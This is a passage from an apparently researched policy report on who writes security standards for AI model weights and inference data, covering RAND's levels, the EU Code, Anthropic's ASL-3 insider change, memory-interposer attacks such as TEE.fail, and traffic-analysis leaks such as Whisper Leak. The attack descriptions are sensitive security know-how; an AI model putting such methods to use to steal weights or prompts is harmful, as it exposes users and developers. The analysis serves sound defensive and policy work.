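Under the third draft, companies were to protect unreleased weights from well-resourced non-state attackers, including insiders, and to meet at least RAND's SL3 or an equivalent. The draft pointed to SL4 or SL5 where the risk was greater. In the final Code, each company instead defines its own "Security Goal", which names the attackers it means to stop. These must include outside non-state attackers, insiders, and any others the company expects.

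These are roughly the attackers that SL3 is meant to stop, so the change affects the strength of protection more than the range of attackers covered. SL3 has a published list of measures and aims for a system that can "likely thwart" such people. A company that writes its own goal can describe the attackers but say less about how likely it is to stop them. The final Code partly makes up for this with an appendix of specific measures, such as strong encryption of stored weights and a register of everywhere they are kept. A company may replace one of these measures if the substitute achieves the same purpose. Payment card rules also allow substitutes, but an outside assessor often judges them.

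The test for capture starts with differences in content, such as the loss of a named level. There is also some evidence that companies had the opportunity to ask for this change. Corporate Europe Observatory complained in 2025 that they had their own workshops with the chairs while most other participants had less access. That doesn't show that a company asked for the change, and the chairs had legitimate reasons to make it themselves. RAND had said that its levels were not a standard, and citing them in a European legal text would have tied companies to a list that an American institute could rewrite or abandon.

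The test also requires harm, and nobody has shown that a company that signed the Code protects its weights less well than it would have under the March wording. The Commission could still reject a weak goal as inadequate under the Act, which would restore much of what the draft had promised. Having independent chairs did not prevent a late change towards what the companies would have preferred, but the chairs may have made that change for their own reasons.

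The EU's other text, a cybersecurity standard for high-risk AI systems such as those used in hiring or medicine, is less directly about model weights. JTC 21, a European committee in which companies and consultants hold many of the known seats, is writing it. The AI Act requires the standard to address tampering with training data, inputs designed to fool a model, and attacks on confidentiality, among other threats. Theft of weights could count as an attack on confidentiality, but the standard is mainly for the finished system, not the company that trained the model inside it. The committee circulates its working drafts among its members, so outsiders can't follow a clause from version to version as they could with the Code.

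### Rules that companies write for themselves

Companies have also written security texts, both together and alone. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and its members fund it. In 2024 it published a short paper on basic security practices, which builds on ordinary cybersecurity and gives members advice rather than required security levels. The Forum also arranges for members to warn one another about threats, and NIST's workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), include this on the agenda. Sharing warnings takes little effort and helps every member, and the theory of industry panels predicts that companies will agree on such measures first.

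Anthropic's standard is more demanding, and it is easier to examine because the company publishes each version. Its Responsible Scaling Policy ties security to what a model can do. For example, a model that could seriously help someone make a biological or chemical weapon needs a set of protections called ASL-3. These are meant to stop criminals and most hacking groups, but not states that target the company specifically.

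On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the threat model of its ASL-3 standard, which would no longer have to stop "sophisticated insiders", meaning employees with lasting or temporary access to systems that process the weights, or insiders whom a state had recruited or coerced. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, pointed out that the exemption could cover a large part of Anthropic's technical staff.

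Here both the difference and the drafter are clear. The timing suggests that Anthropic would have struggled to meet the old wording by its release date, although a company preparing to apply a standard for the first time is also likely to find flaws in it. There is a good-faith argument for the change, since the people who handle weights every day are the hardest to defend against and RAND's experts disagreed about what it takes to stop strong attackers. But RAND includes disgruntled employees among those SL3 should stop, so on this point ASL-3 became weaker than the RAND level with the same number.

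This is closer to what the power companies did when they listed their own critical assets than to capture, since no public body had asked Anthropic to write the rule. Anthropic also did several things that a company writing only for its own convenience might have avoided. When it released Claude Opus 4, it announced that two people had to approve some kinds of access to weights and that it had begun to limit outbound bandwidth from the systems that hold them. It also recorded the change on insiders in a public list of revisions, where critics found it.

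Anthropic later signed the EU Code, which requires a company's Security Goal to include insider threats. The Code doesn't specify which insiders, so a company might satisfy it by guarding against staff who never handle the weights. A company can also change its own policy more easily than anyone can change the Code, and Anthropic rewrote its whole policy in February 2026.

### Reading the texts against their drafters

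| Text | Drafters | Who pays | Attackers it is meant to stop | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's levels | Research institute, with one author from a security firm | Donors | Five classes, from amateurs to the strongest states | Which level to aim for, and how |
| SL5 draft | Non-profit staff, with company and government engineers | Not stated | The strongest states | Which models are covered, the bandwidth limit, and whether the building passes |
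| NIST's developer overlay | Agency staff, with open participation | US government | Not yet written | Whether to use it |
| October 2026 practices | Three US agencies, with feedback from a consortium | US government | The company's own AI agents | Whether the risk is acceptable |
| EU Code, final version | Independent chairs | European Commission | At least non-state attackers and insiders | The exact goal, and substitutes for listed measures |
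| Anthropic's ASL-3, May 2025 | The company | The company | Non-state attackers and some insiders | Everything, including later changes |

All of these texts, whoever wrote them, leave the developer to make at least one of the decisions that the older industries had trouble with, such as what the rules cover or who inspects. They include one by independent chairs, one by American intelligence and security officials, and Anthropic's own. The most likely reason is that the texts are voluntary, or nearly so. A drafter who can't compel anyone has to write something that companies will sign, and no agency yet has the inspectors to check a weight enclave.

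Some of the remaining differences fit the drafters' interests. The only text a company wrote alone is also the only one known to have removed a class of insider. The drafters who worked most closely with security engineers wrote the strictest text, and the chairs who needed companies' signatures gave up a fixed level. Each of these differences has another explanation that fits equally well. For instance, the SL5 group set out to write for the highest level, so the strictness of its text was settled before anybody joined.

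The SL5 draft is only weak evidence against the prediction that companies will require only what they already do. It calls for chips that nobody sells and buildings that few private firms have, but no company has promised to follow it. The task force wants companies to be able to adopt SL5 within six months of choosing to, and an engineer can more easily support a very demanding standard when their employer may never adopt it. The prediction will look much stronger if a law or a large customer makes the draft binding and the same companies then press for looser bandwidth limits or for keeping self-certification.

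The draft could also suit the largest companies for the opposite reason, because shielded rooms and a private vetting department are fixed costs that burden smaller rivals most. This motive is possible, but there is little evidence for it. The standard applies only to models above a threshold that each company sets, and most security engineers, whoever employed them, would ask for guarded buildings if the threat model included a state attacker with a billion-dollar budget.

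These six texts are also not fully independent of one another. The SL5 draft takes its target from RAND and its form from NIST, and the third draft of the EU Code also used RAND's levels. Jason Clinton of Anthropic, and Vijay Bolina and Phil Venables, both formerly at Google, are acknowledged in both RAND's report and the SL5 standard, so two texts may recommend the same control because the same person suggested it twice. Limits on output speed, for example, are a good idea on their merits, but their appearance in RAND's SL4, the SL5 draft and Anthropic's own protections adds little to the case for them.

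Nobody yet knows which of these texts protects weights best. No one has published a count of attempted thefts under each, and a successful theft by a state might stay hidden for years. Tests could supply some of the missing evidence sooner. A hired team could try to steal dummy weights from systems built to the EU Code's appendix, ASL-3 and RAND's SL3, with the same time and money for each attempt. The results would depend partly on how well each system was built, so the team would need to test several systems for each standard.

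## Protecting inference data: vendors' specifications and outside attacks

The first standards for model weights deal mostly with developers' losses. The companies that make the hardware and run the services write most of the technical rules for protecting prompts. Outside researchers have tested several of these companies' products.

### Who can read a prompt

When someone sends a question to a chatbot, the browser encrypts it with TLS. A server at the edge of the provider's network decrypts it, checks the account and forwards the text to a machine that runs the model. A processor there splits the text into tokens and passes them to graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the arithmetic. The model produces its answer one token at a time. Most services stream the answer, encrypting and sending each token, or a small group of tokens, as soon as it is ready.

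| Stage | Who could read the text | Usual protection |
|---|---|---|
| The user's device | Anyone who controls the device | Passwords and device encryption |
| The network | Nobody without the keys, though an observer sees sizes and times | TLS |
| The provider's entry server | The provider, or a contractor that runs the server | Access rules |
| The machine running the model | Administrators, intruders and technicians | Access rules, and confidential computing if the provider uses it |
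| Logs | Staff, and anyone who steals the logs or gets a court order | Encryption, access rules and deletion |

A provider can keep the prompt from being exposed at the entry server by having the user's device encrypt it so that only a protected area on the last machine has the key to decrypt it. The prompt's secrecy then depends on how well the hardware protects that area.

### The protected area and its memory

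The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) lists three assurances that a protected area provides: outsiders can't read its data, change its data, or change its program. Outsiders may include the operating system, the cloud company's administrators, and the machine's owner "or anyone else with physical access to the hardware".

Circuits inside the processor block other programs from reading protected data. Most data sits in separate memory modules, so the processor encrypts whatever it writes there and decrypts it when reading it back. Intel's older system, SGX, protects a single program. Its newer one, TDX, protects a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. *Intel TDX Demystified*, by Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, describes how TDX encrypts the virtual machine's memory and the processor's working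 state. AMD's SEV-SNP does a similar job.

Intel accepted a weakness in its server chips' memory encryption so that they could encrypt more memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value, so someone watching the wires can't decrypt a value directly but can tell when it recurs. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) calls this a step back from SGX on personal computers, which had stronger protection but could encrypt only 512 megabytes. The server version was meant to reach a terabyte. A large AI model would not have fitted into the older design, so Intel had an engineering reason for the change.

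The model also needs protected GPUs. Nvidia's first protected GPU, the H100, shipped in 2023, according to a timeline by the blog Unmitigated Risk. It encrypts the data it exchanges with the processor and signs its own attestation, so a careful user checks evidence from both chips. The SL5 draft would also have the links between GPUs encrypted.

### A chain of signatures

Attestation is supposed to let the user's device verify which program will receive the prompt. On an Intel server, Intel issues a certificate for a key that belongs to one machine. An Intel program uses that machine key to certify a second key, and another Intel program uses the second key to sign reports about the software that is running. A thief with the machine key can generate their own second key, certify it, and sign false reports that pass every check.

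A company can also buy the hardware without using most of these protections. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) describes three levels of use. At the first, a company switches on memory protection but nobody checks any attestation, which the consortium says doesn't count as confidential computing. At the second, a key server checks the virtual machine before releasing keys, but an administrator who can log in may still change what runs inside. At the third, the check covers the application itself, and the virtual machine has no remote login.

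Even at the third level, attestation mostly describes the software as it was at startup. If an intruder later exploits a flaw in the program, the reports will look the same as before. Once somebody discovers the flaw, the key server can refuse machines that run the affected version.

A user who relies on attestation has to trust the chip's maker, the program's authors, and whoever decides which software fingerprints are acceptable. In public clouds, the user often has to trust the provider too, because it supplies part of the software that gathers the evidence. The user also has to trust the people who guard the building, and this requirement has been the most disputed.

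### Who writes the specifications

Chip makers write the specifications for the protected area and the memory encryption, since nobody else knows the chips well enough. Cloud companies choose which features to offer and how much evidence customers may ask for. Both kinds of company belong to the Confidential Computing Consortium, whose leading members in 2022 included Arm, Google, Huawei, Intel, Meta and Microsoft, according to ABI Research's *Confidential Computing Consortium Sets the Scene*. An Nvidia software architect chairs the consortium's technical advisory council and was lead editor of the 2026 guide.

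The IETF has standardised the vocabulary and general architecture of attestation, and the consortium borrows its terms. That work makes evidence from different chips easier to exchange, but it doesn't determine which attacks a chip has to withstand.

Some companies write specifications for their own services. In 2024 Apple announced Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for a phone. The phone sends a request only to servers whose software fingerprint appears in a public log. Apple publishes the server software for researchers to examine, along with source code for some components, and offers up to $1 million for reports of serious flaws. In June 2025 Anthropic and Pattern Labs, now Irregular, published a design for confidential inference that covers prompts as well as weights. Outsiders can criticise the architecture, but the paper provides no running software for them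 to check.

Openness also varies within one machine. Intel and AMD have published source code for some of their security firmware but keep the circuit designs secret. *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, by Reshetova and Bilbao, one of whom works at Intel, is the Linux operating system's public document on the threats to confidential virtual machines. It draws on Intel's expertise, but Intel doesn't control the text, because anyone may propose a change.

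### Attacks on the memory wires

In autumn 2025 two groups of university researchers published attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and the rest of the computer. All of the attacks require physical access to the machine.

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed the first attack, Battering RAM. It uses a device that KU Leuven says costs less than 50 euros. The device behaves normally at first, then redirects protected memory addresses to locations the attacker controls. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the attack defeated both SGX and SEV-SNP on machines with DDR4, an older type of memory. On SGX, it let the researchers read and change protected data at will.

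WireTap, an attack developed by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, reads data without altering it. The researchers inferred protected data on DDR4 machines from repeating encrypted values, using second-hand equipment costing under $1,000, according to SecurityWeek. They extracted an SGX attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

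Chuang and colleagues then extended the method to current servers with DDR5 memory and called the attack TEE.fail. Their equipment again cost under $1,000, compared with about $170,000 in earlier research, and they needed little more than tweezers, a soldering iron and an outdated signal analyser. They obtained a machine key from an Intel server whose status was "UpToDate", meaning that it had every security update, and could then sign any report they liked. On AMD's newest server chips, they extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine, despite a feature that AMD had added to stop other software from reading its encrypted data.

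The forged Intel reports also let the researchers bypass Nvidia's protection without breaking the GPU itself. They presented a genuine attestation from a GPU in another computer as their own and ran a chatbot interface with no protection. A user's device would have accepted this machine and sent it prompts, and the machine's operator could have recorded every one.

These experiments didn't involve a large AI company's own data centre, where an attacker would first need to get past the guards or have a job on site. But an attacker could steal the machine key from a server in a basement and use it elsewhere to impersonate one in a guarded data centre, unless the user's device also checks which machines belong to that data centre.

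Intel said that the SGX attacks fell outside the protection it had promised, as it had stated in a 2021 paper, and that it would not issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. It kept that position for the newer machines in its notice on *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD took the same view of physical attacks, and SC Media reported that neither company planned a fix. By contrast, a flaw that Google found in February 2025 in how AMD chips check their internal code did get a CVE. A vendor's threat model therefore affects who has to address a weakness, as well as what protection the vendor promises.

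Partial remedies exist. Intel pointed to an integrity mode on newer processors that can help against the kind of redirection Battering RAM used, but did not offer it as an answer to WireTap. Intel (2026) lists this mode as one of two for TDX, so an operator may run TDX without it. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a software update could not change the memory encryption on existing chips. Several blockchain projects that relied on the hardware have since begun to check that a processor is in a secure location, or to accept only processors on a list.

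### Topics inferred from encrypted traffic

Conversations can also leak to people who are nowhere near the server. TLS hides the text of a message but not its approximate length, because it adds a roughly constant number of bytes. When a chatbot streams its answer, an observer on the network sees a series of sizes and delays that depend partly on the words.

*Whisper Leak*, by two Microsoft researchers (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), tested whether packet sizes and times reveal a conversation's topic. The researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models, and mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained software to pick out the money-laundering conversations from sizes and times alone. They tested it on 20 versions of the question not used in training. On a scale where 100% means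 perfect separation, 17 of the 28 models scored above 97%. The least exposed, an Amazon model, scored 71%.

McDonald and Bar Or also estimated how the software would perform if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the topic. For 17 models, every conversation it flagged would be about the topic, but it would catch between 5% and 20% of all the conversations that were.

This projection is much less certain than it sounds. The published figures imply that each test contained only about 2,340 unrelated questions. One false alarm among them would equal about four per 10,000 ordinary conversations. With only a one-in-five chance of catching the one target conversation, fewer than 5% of the flags would be right. McDonald and Bar Or caution that they extrapolated from the test data, but also note that a spy could gather more training data or watch the same person repeatedly, and a government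 willing to question innocent people might not mind false alarms.

The researchers notified providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced protections in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to add protections or never answered. The study doesn't name them, so customers can't tell from it whether their own provider is one of them. OpenAI and Microsoft now add text of random length to each streamed message. In a test on one model hosted by Microsoft, this lowered the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending five tokens at a time worked well for most models, but for one OpenAI model it lowered the score only from 98.2% to 94.8%. Injecting fake messages had a similar effect on that model and typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

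Microsoft said in its *Whisper Leak* announcement (2025) that the attack no longer posed a practical risk to its own service. A score of 92.9% may be too low to find one conversation in 10,000, but Microsoft was judging its own fix. *NetEcho* (2025) examined defences at companies including OpenAI and DeepSeek and found that the traffic still leaked significant information. Its method aims to recover whole conversations from that information.

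A later study, *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the problem is general. The researchers recorded 60,000 encrypted conversations with ten models. Their software identified the model 97.7% of the time and chose the right one of six kinds of prompt 76.7% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing. But they ran downloadable models on their own server and gave their software the list of possible answers in advance. The software would probably do worse on a busy commercial service, where people ask about anything.

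No one broke TLS in any of these studies. TLS 1.3 lets a sender pad messages to hide their length but leaves the amount of padding to the application. The AI companies chose streaming because users dislike waiting. The leak resulted from these two decisions together, and neither the IETF's standard nor a chip maker's specification required anyone to fix it. The companies' mixed replies fit the economic prediction that companies will underprotect data whose loss mainly harms users, though four large providers acted within about four months without a law requiring it.

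### Who should set the threat model

The memory products met their makers' specifications but lacked protection that some users had good reason to expect. The Confidential Computing Consortium's 2022 analysis listed "bus and cache monitoring" among the basic physical attacks that confidential computing covers. Intel, a consortium member, had excluded such attacks a year earlier. The analysis warned of "grey areas" that vendors might treat differently, especially attacks that alter or replay data, but a buyer who read only that paper could still have expected protection against WireTap.

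The consortium's 2026 guide states that the technology doesn't cover all physical attacks and depends partly on the data centre's own security. Such a change from the older threat model can be a sign of capture, particularly when an editor comes from a company whose product the attacks affected. But the guide is an introduction for new users and does not formally revise that model. Its warning is also accurate and helps buyers.

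The vendors have a reasonable case for limiting which attacks their specifications cover. A determined attacker with a laboratory can eventually open any chip, so a promise to stop every attack would be false. Stronger memory encryption reduces speed or capacity, and customers who keep their servers in guarded buildings may not want to accept that tradeoff. Chip makers must also settle the design years before anyone buys the product. Intel advises users to find out how well the machines they rely on are physically protected.

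That advice works for a bank renting servers from a large cloud company it already trusts. It works badly for a customer who bought confidential computing to avoid trusting the machine's owner, because the owner also controls physical access to it. It is nearly useless to a chatbot user, who can't inspect the building or choose the chip.

Outsiders also need to check the vendors' estimate of an attacker's costs. The consortium says it aims to make attacks on protected data not "economically or logically viable", and whether it succeeds depends on what an attack costs. Having to buy $170,000 of equipment would deter many thieves who would readily spend $1,000. University researchers, who had no product to defend, found the lower figure.

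It would help to separate the chip's threat model from the service's. The chip maker has to write the chip's threat model, because only it knows what the circuits can do. The service's threat model covers what should happen to a user's prompt if a technician is dishonest or a key leaks, and the chip maker has no special knowledge of how much harm either would cause. The provider can add protections that the chip lacks, such as a check on which machines are genuine or a guard who doesn't work for the server team.

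Other bodies have begun to write threat models. ANSSI, the French government's cybersecurity agency, concluded that confidential computing is not enough on its own to secure a whole system. It also found that the technology is not enough to meet the section of its own cloud rules on access to data under foreign law. A chip maker would probably not have listed a foreign court order as a threat. Including that threat also suits a government that wants sensitive data kept with European providers, so ANSSI isn't a neutral drafter either. In the United States, MITRE (2026), a non-profit that does research for the government, hosts a working group's threat model for attestation and has opened it to public review. The group admits that its list isn't exhaustive and that it hasn't yet tested the proposed protections on a working system.

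The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to take "appropriate" technical and organisational measures, considering the state of the art, the cost, and the risk to the people whose data they hold. It gives encryption as an example but leaves the technical content to companies, regulators' guidance, and codes of conduct that industry bodies can draft for approval.

This wording specifies whose losses count, which the vendors' specifications don't. It also adapts to new research, since a measure that was appropriate when an attack cost $170,000 may not be appropriate when it costs $1,000. But the company makes the first judgement and often learns only after a breach whether a regulator agrees. A small clinic with no hardware specialist will probably follow the vendor's documentation and so adopt the vendor's threat model, without anyone having weighed the interests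 of the clinic's patients.

### Privacy against logs

Better protection for prompts can make a service harder to run and monitor. At its strictest level, the consortium's 2026 guide restricts logs and telemetry (automatic reports on how a machine is working) because they could leak protected data. The guide accepts that this may make it harder to keep the service available. The restriction could also prevent the security team from seeing an intruder's actions, or the developer from seeing a user's attempt to get the model's help with a weapon.

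Apple designed Private Cloud Compute without remote login for administrators, and the system releases only the kinds of log entry that Apple has specified in advance. Apple could accept these limits more easily than most developers, because its service mainly helps people with everyday tasks on their phones. A developer whose model could help a skilled criminal has a stronger reason to monitor how people use it.

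Regulations also push companies both to keep data and to delete it. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, and companies to keep those logs for at least six months. The GDPR requires companies to keep personal data no longer than they need it. Companies can in principle comply with both, since an event log need not contain the whole prompt, but an investigator often needs the prompt to understand the event.

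One compromise is to run a misuse detector inside the protected area and let out only its alerts. Attestation could show users which detector is running, although publishing the detector would let criminals practise against it. Staff would need to see the conversation behind an alert to tell a novelist researching poisons from a poisoner, but then each false alarm would expose an innocent user's conversation. At a service with ten million conversations a day, false alarms in 0.1% of them would send staff 10,000 innocent conversations daily. The detector would also miss a thief who spreads the work over hundreds of accounts, unless it could compare them.

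The drafters' interests would affect how a standard strikes this balance. Developers gain from logs that protect their models or help improve them, and a security agency may want access for its own reasons. Privacy advocates would prefer to delete the logs, but they aren't held responsible for abuse that goes unnoticed. Professional security engineers, who would fill many seats on a panel of independent experts, usually want more logs.

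Rules about stored text would not be enough to protect inference data, because employers and network owners can learn a good deal without access to that text. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) considered whether companies could find unapproved AI programs by analysing encrypted traffic. It warned that software which infers topics comes "uncomfortably close to the content" that such a tool should not examine. A standard that required deletion of every prompt would still permit such inference, unless it also treated the size and timing of messages as inference data.

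## Proposals for who should set AI security standards

Proposals for who should write AI security standards rest on expert judgement, because no one has yet asked rival bodies to write the same standard and compared the results. Some of these proposals come from people who would run, advise or answer to the body they recommend.

### RAND's four options

The most detailed proposals about security itself come from Mitch and colleagues, who compared the American security regimes for RAND. RAND initiated the study itself and paid for it from operating income and gifts, including some from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of research on AI risk. RAND says donors have no influence on its findings.

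Besides the comparison and a review of published work, the team conducted 17 interviews between January and March 2025 with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. Relatively few of them worked at AI companies at the time (the study gives no number), and some federal officials were reluctant to talk because a new administration was taking over. Most questions were about which controls AI companies found hard to adopt and where the government could help. The team's views on who should be in charge are therefore based mainly on what happened in other industries.

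Mitch and colleagues set out four options. In the first, Congress would make security standards binding on developers of high-risk models, and the AI centre at the Department of Commerce would set and enforce them. The president would appoint a five-member board, with the Senate's approval, to decide which developers face the strictest rules. The suggested threshold for those rules is 10²⁶ arithmetic operations used in training a model. Developers above it would have to defend against foreign states, and teams from the NSA or CISA would try to break into their systems.

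Under the second option, the government would authorise developers that want to sell to federal agencies, as it already does with cloud companies. A model that handles secret data would need the equivalent of SL5, which RAND had believed nobody could reach in 2024. The third option is an industry consortium that would certify its members. AI developers and security specialists would write its requirements, and government officials would attend without a vote. The fourth option would let each company choose its own practices, while the government would help with technical standards, intelligence, break-in tests and staff vetting.

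| Option | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Success at keeping the burden low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding government standards | High | High | Low |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Voluntary collaboration | Low | Low | High |

Binding standards score well because a law would cover every high-risk developer, with fines for the worst violations that might start at $10 million and grow by $5 million a day. Companies could refuse to join a voluntary scheme, so its requirements would have to be light. In the industry's favour, Mitch and colleagues argue that companies may follow rules more willingly if they helped to write them. The ratings in the last column are less certain than they look, since the burden of industry certification is listed as moderate in another table in the same study.

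These ratings are of limited use for choosing a drafter. In every row, the security rating is the same as the compliance rating, so the two may reflect a single judgement about how much each scheme can make companies do. The options also differ in legal force as well as in drafter, since the government's standards bind every high-risk developer and the industry's bind only companies that volunteer. Mitch and colleagues mention commercial interests, but they expect the industry scheme to be lenient largely because companies could stay out. That reason would not apply if legislators made an industry-written standard compulsory, as Congress did for the power grid, but none of the four options covers that arrangement.

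### Models from finance and aviation

Most of the 2026 debate has been about testing and auditing AI models, especially before release. The main proposals barely cover the protection of model weights, so applying them to a standard for weight security is an inference.

On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for the brokerage firms that fund it. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA and can amend its rules directly, whereas the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can only send back the standards that the power industry drafts.

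Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* describes a proposed body that AI companies would fund. Independent members, such as winners of the Turing Award in computing, would hold a majority on its board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States.

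Hassabis published the plan as a personal essay. He runs a company that would help pay for the body and have to pass its tests. Within a week, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input.

Nine days after the essay, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy published the fullest reply, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Nguyen used to be the NSA's chief AI officer, Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser, and Duffy directs an AI programme at the council. They argue from experience. The article describes no research method and names no funder.

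Nguyen and colleagues accepted that a body like FINRA could work, but doubted that a majority of independent board members would be enough to protect it if the companies provided all its funding. FINRA already requires public members of its board to outnumber industry members, and people still worry that the public members' interests shift over time. Nguyen and colleagues compared the plan with the credit rating agencies of 2008, which collected fees from the companies whose bonds they rated.

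Under one proposal, only funders outside the AI industry would pay to define "safe" and "tested". AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, and organisations such as RAND and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, would run the tests. Companies would commit funding and model access together, for several years, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either.

The rule about money applies well to weight security, because a company has much the same incentive to weaken a rule on encryption as a rule on testing. The warning about spies applies directly, because a body with early access to every leading model would become one of the world's most valuable espionage targets. If it received copies of the weights, it would need the same guards and isolated networks as the developers. It could avoid this by testing each model on the developer's own machines, but then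 the developer might see the tests.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that could block unsafe models, according to Axios. Anthropic would be subject to that agency. The FAA does not write all the technical standards it uses. For aircraft software, it accepts a standard from RTCA, a private organisation whose committees include manufacturers.

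Anthropic has since drafted a bill that gives the government narrower powers than that comparison suggests. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the largest developers would publish their own safety plans, and outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would review them. To stop a model, the department would have to show a federal judge a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Poor security for model weights would probably not meet that test on its own.

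Crowell & Moring's *Proposed AI Governance Framework* (2026) describes a proposal by Senator Maria Cantwell under which NIST, a federal agency, would write and regularly update standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. Developers couldn't release such a system until an independent auditor had confirmed that it met the standards.

### The White House Accord

The US government has so far chosen self-regulation. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), each company promised internal controls that monitor its models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the team and the auditor. The controls cover dangers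 such as chemical weapons and models that break into other people's systems. As the law firm describes them, none of the promises specifically addresses outsiders who steal weights or prompts.

The Accord could still affect who writes security standards, because its signatories agreed to "meet regularly to establish standards". They would then be a panel of regulated companies setting standards without outside approval. Because the signatories are competitors, agreeing on common rules could also break antitrust law. Crowell & Moring note that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

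CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the White House announced deadlines for the companies that signed the accord after a meeting on December 3. The companies would form their internal teams and hire auditors by December 31, 2026, and set minimum internal standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. They would also aim to have their board committees meet by the January date. Letting each company hire its own auditor repeats the arrangement under which payment card scanners certified a shop full of security flaws.

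Tam reports in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that Congress has yet to pass bipartisan proposals to require independent audits and tests before release. Some states have gone further, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

### Independent experts

The best reason to let independent experts write a standard is that they don't have to pay for the protections they require. A group of experts can also average out some of its members' errors. Independent experts may also be more acceptable abroad. Nguyen and colleagues expect governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to hesitate to accept an American body funded by industry.

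There may not be enough of these experts. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the people who can test the most capable models increasingly work for private companies, and the same is probably true of people who have guarded a large AI data centre. An engineer who has left such a company may still own shares in it worth far more than any panel fee.

A drafting panel can be small. Thirteen chairs and vice-chairs led the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice, and the power industry's drafting team had 16 voting members in 2009. Paying 15 specialists $500,000 each would cost $7.5 million a year, about a tenth of the $78 million that RAND cited for training GPT-4. The panel could require members to sell their shares and wait a year or two before joining an AI company, and it could question company engineers without giving them a vote. Nguyen and colleagues also propose scholarships in return for service,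 which should widen the choice of experts, but only after several years.

Deciding who should provide the $7.5 million is harder. Private donors may have strong views about AI, and a legislature can cut an annual budget. Companies could not threaten to stop paying a compulsory levy, but it would break Nguyen and colleagues' rule against using industry money to define standards.

### Panels of the regulated companies

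Company engineers know which controls would interrupt a training run and which ones staff already bypass. Mitch and colleagues think an industry body could also update its rules more often as threats change. The payment card council revised its standard frequently, but the power industry took years to rewrite its own.

The engineers would have a conflict of interest, because their employers would save money on every control left out of the standard. The small number of leading AI developers makes this worse in one respect, because a handful of companies can agree on a weak standard, or one that newcomers can't afford to meet, as quickly as on a good one. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) argues from the history of finance that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight.

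Supporters of industry drafting can answer that a public agency could reject bad drafts, as FERC does. The law may also require the agency to have that power, because courts have generally let private organisations regulate other companies only under a government agency's supervision. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) describes a paper by Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas on whether the American constitution would permit a body like FINRA for AI.

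Having an agency review draft standards works only if its reviewers can identify flaws in them. Lawyers who can spot an escape clause might miss a technical gap, such as a definition of a protected area that omits the cables between two racks of chips.

### Government agencies

Government agencies can use classified intelligence when writing security standards. If a foreign spy service has found a way into a common encryption device, the NSA may know, while a panel of professors without access to that intelligence could keep recommending the device for years. An agency can also be given legal power to enforce its standard, and it is at least indirectly accountable to the voters whom a theft might harm.

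But the government may lack the staff to write the standard. Frazier argues that the government's existing systems are poorly suited to detecting the risks of advanced models or judging the companies' safeguards, and NIST is still waiting for the resources to produce its overlay for AI developers. A change of administration can also interrupt the work, as it interrupted RAND's interviews. Some agencies also want to read other people's encrypted data, which makes their advice on protecting prompts less reliable.

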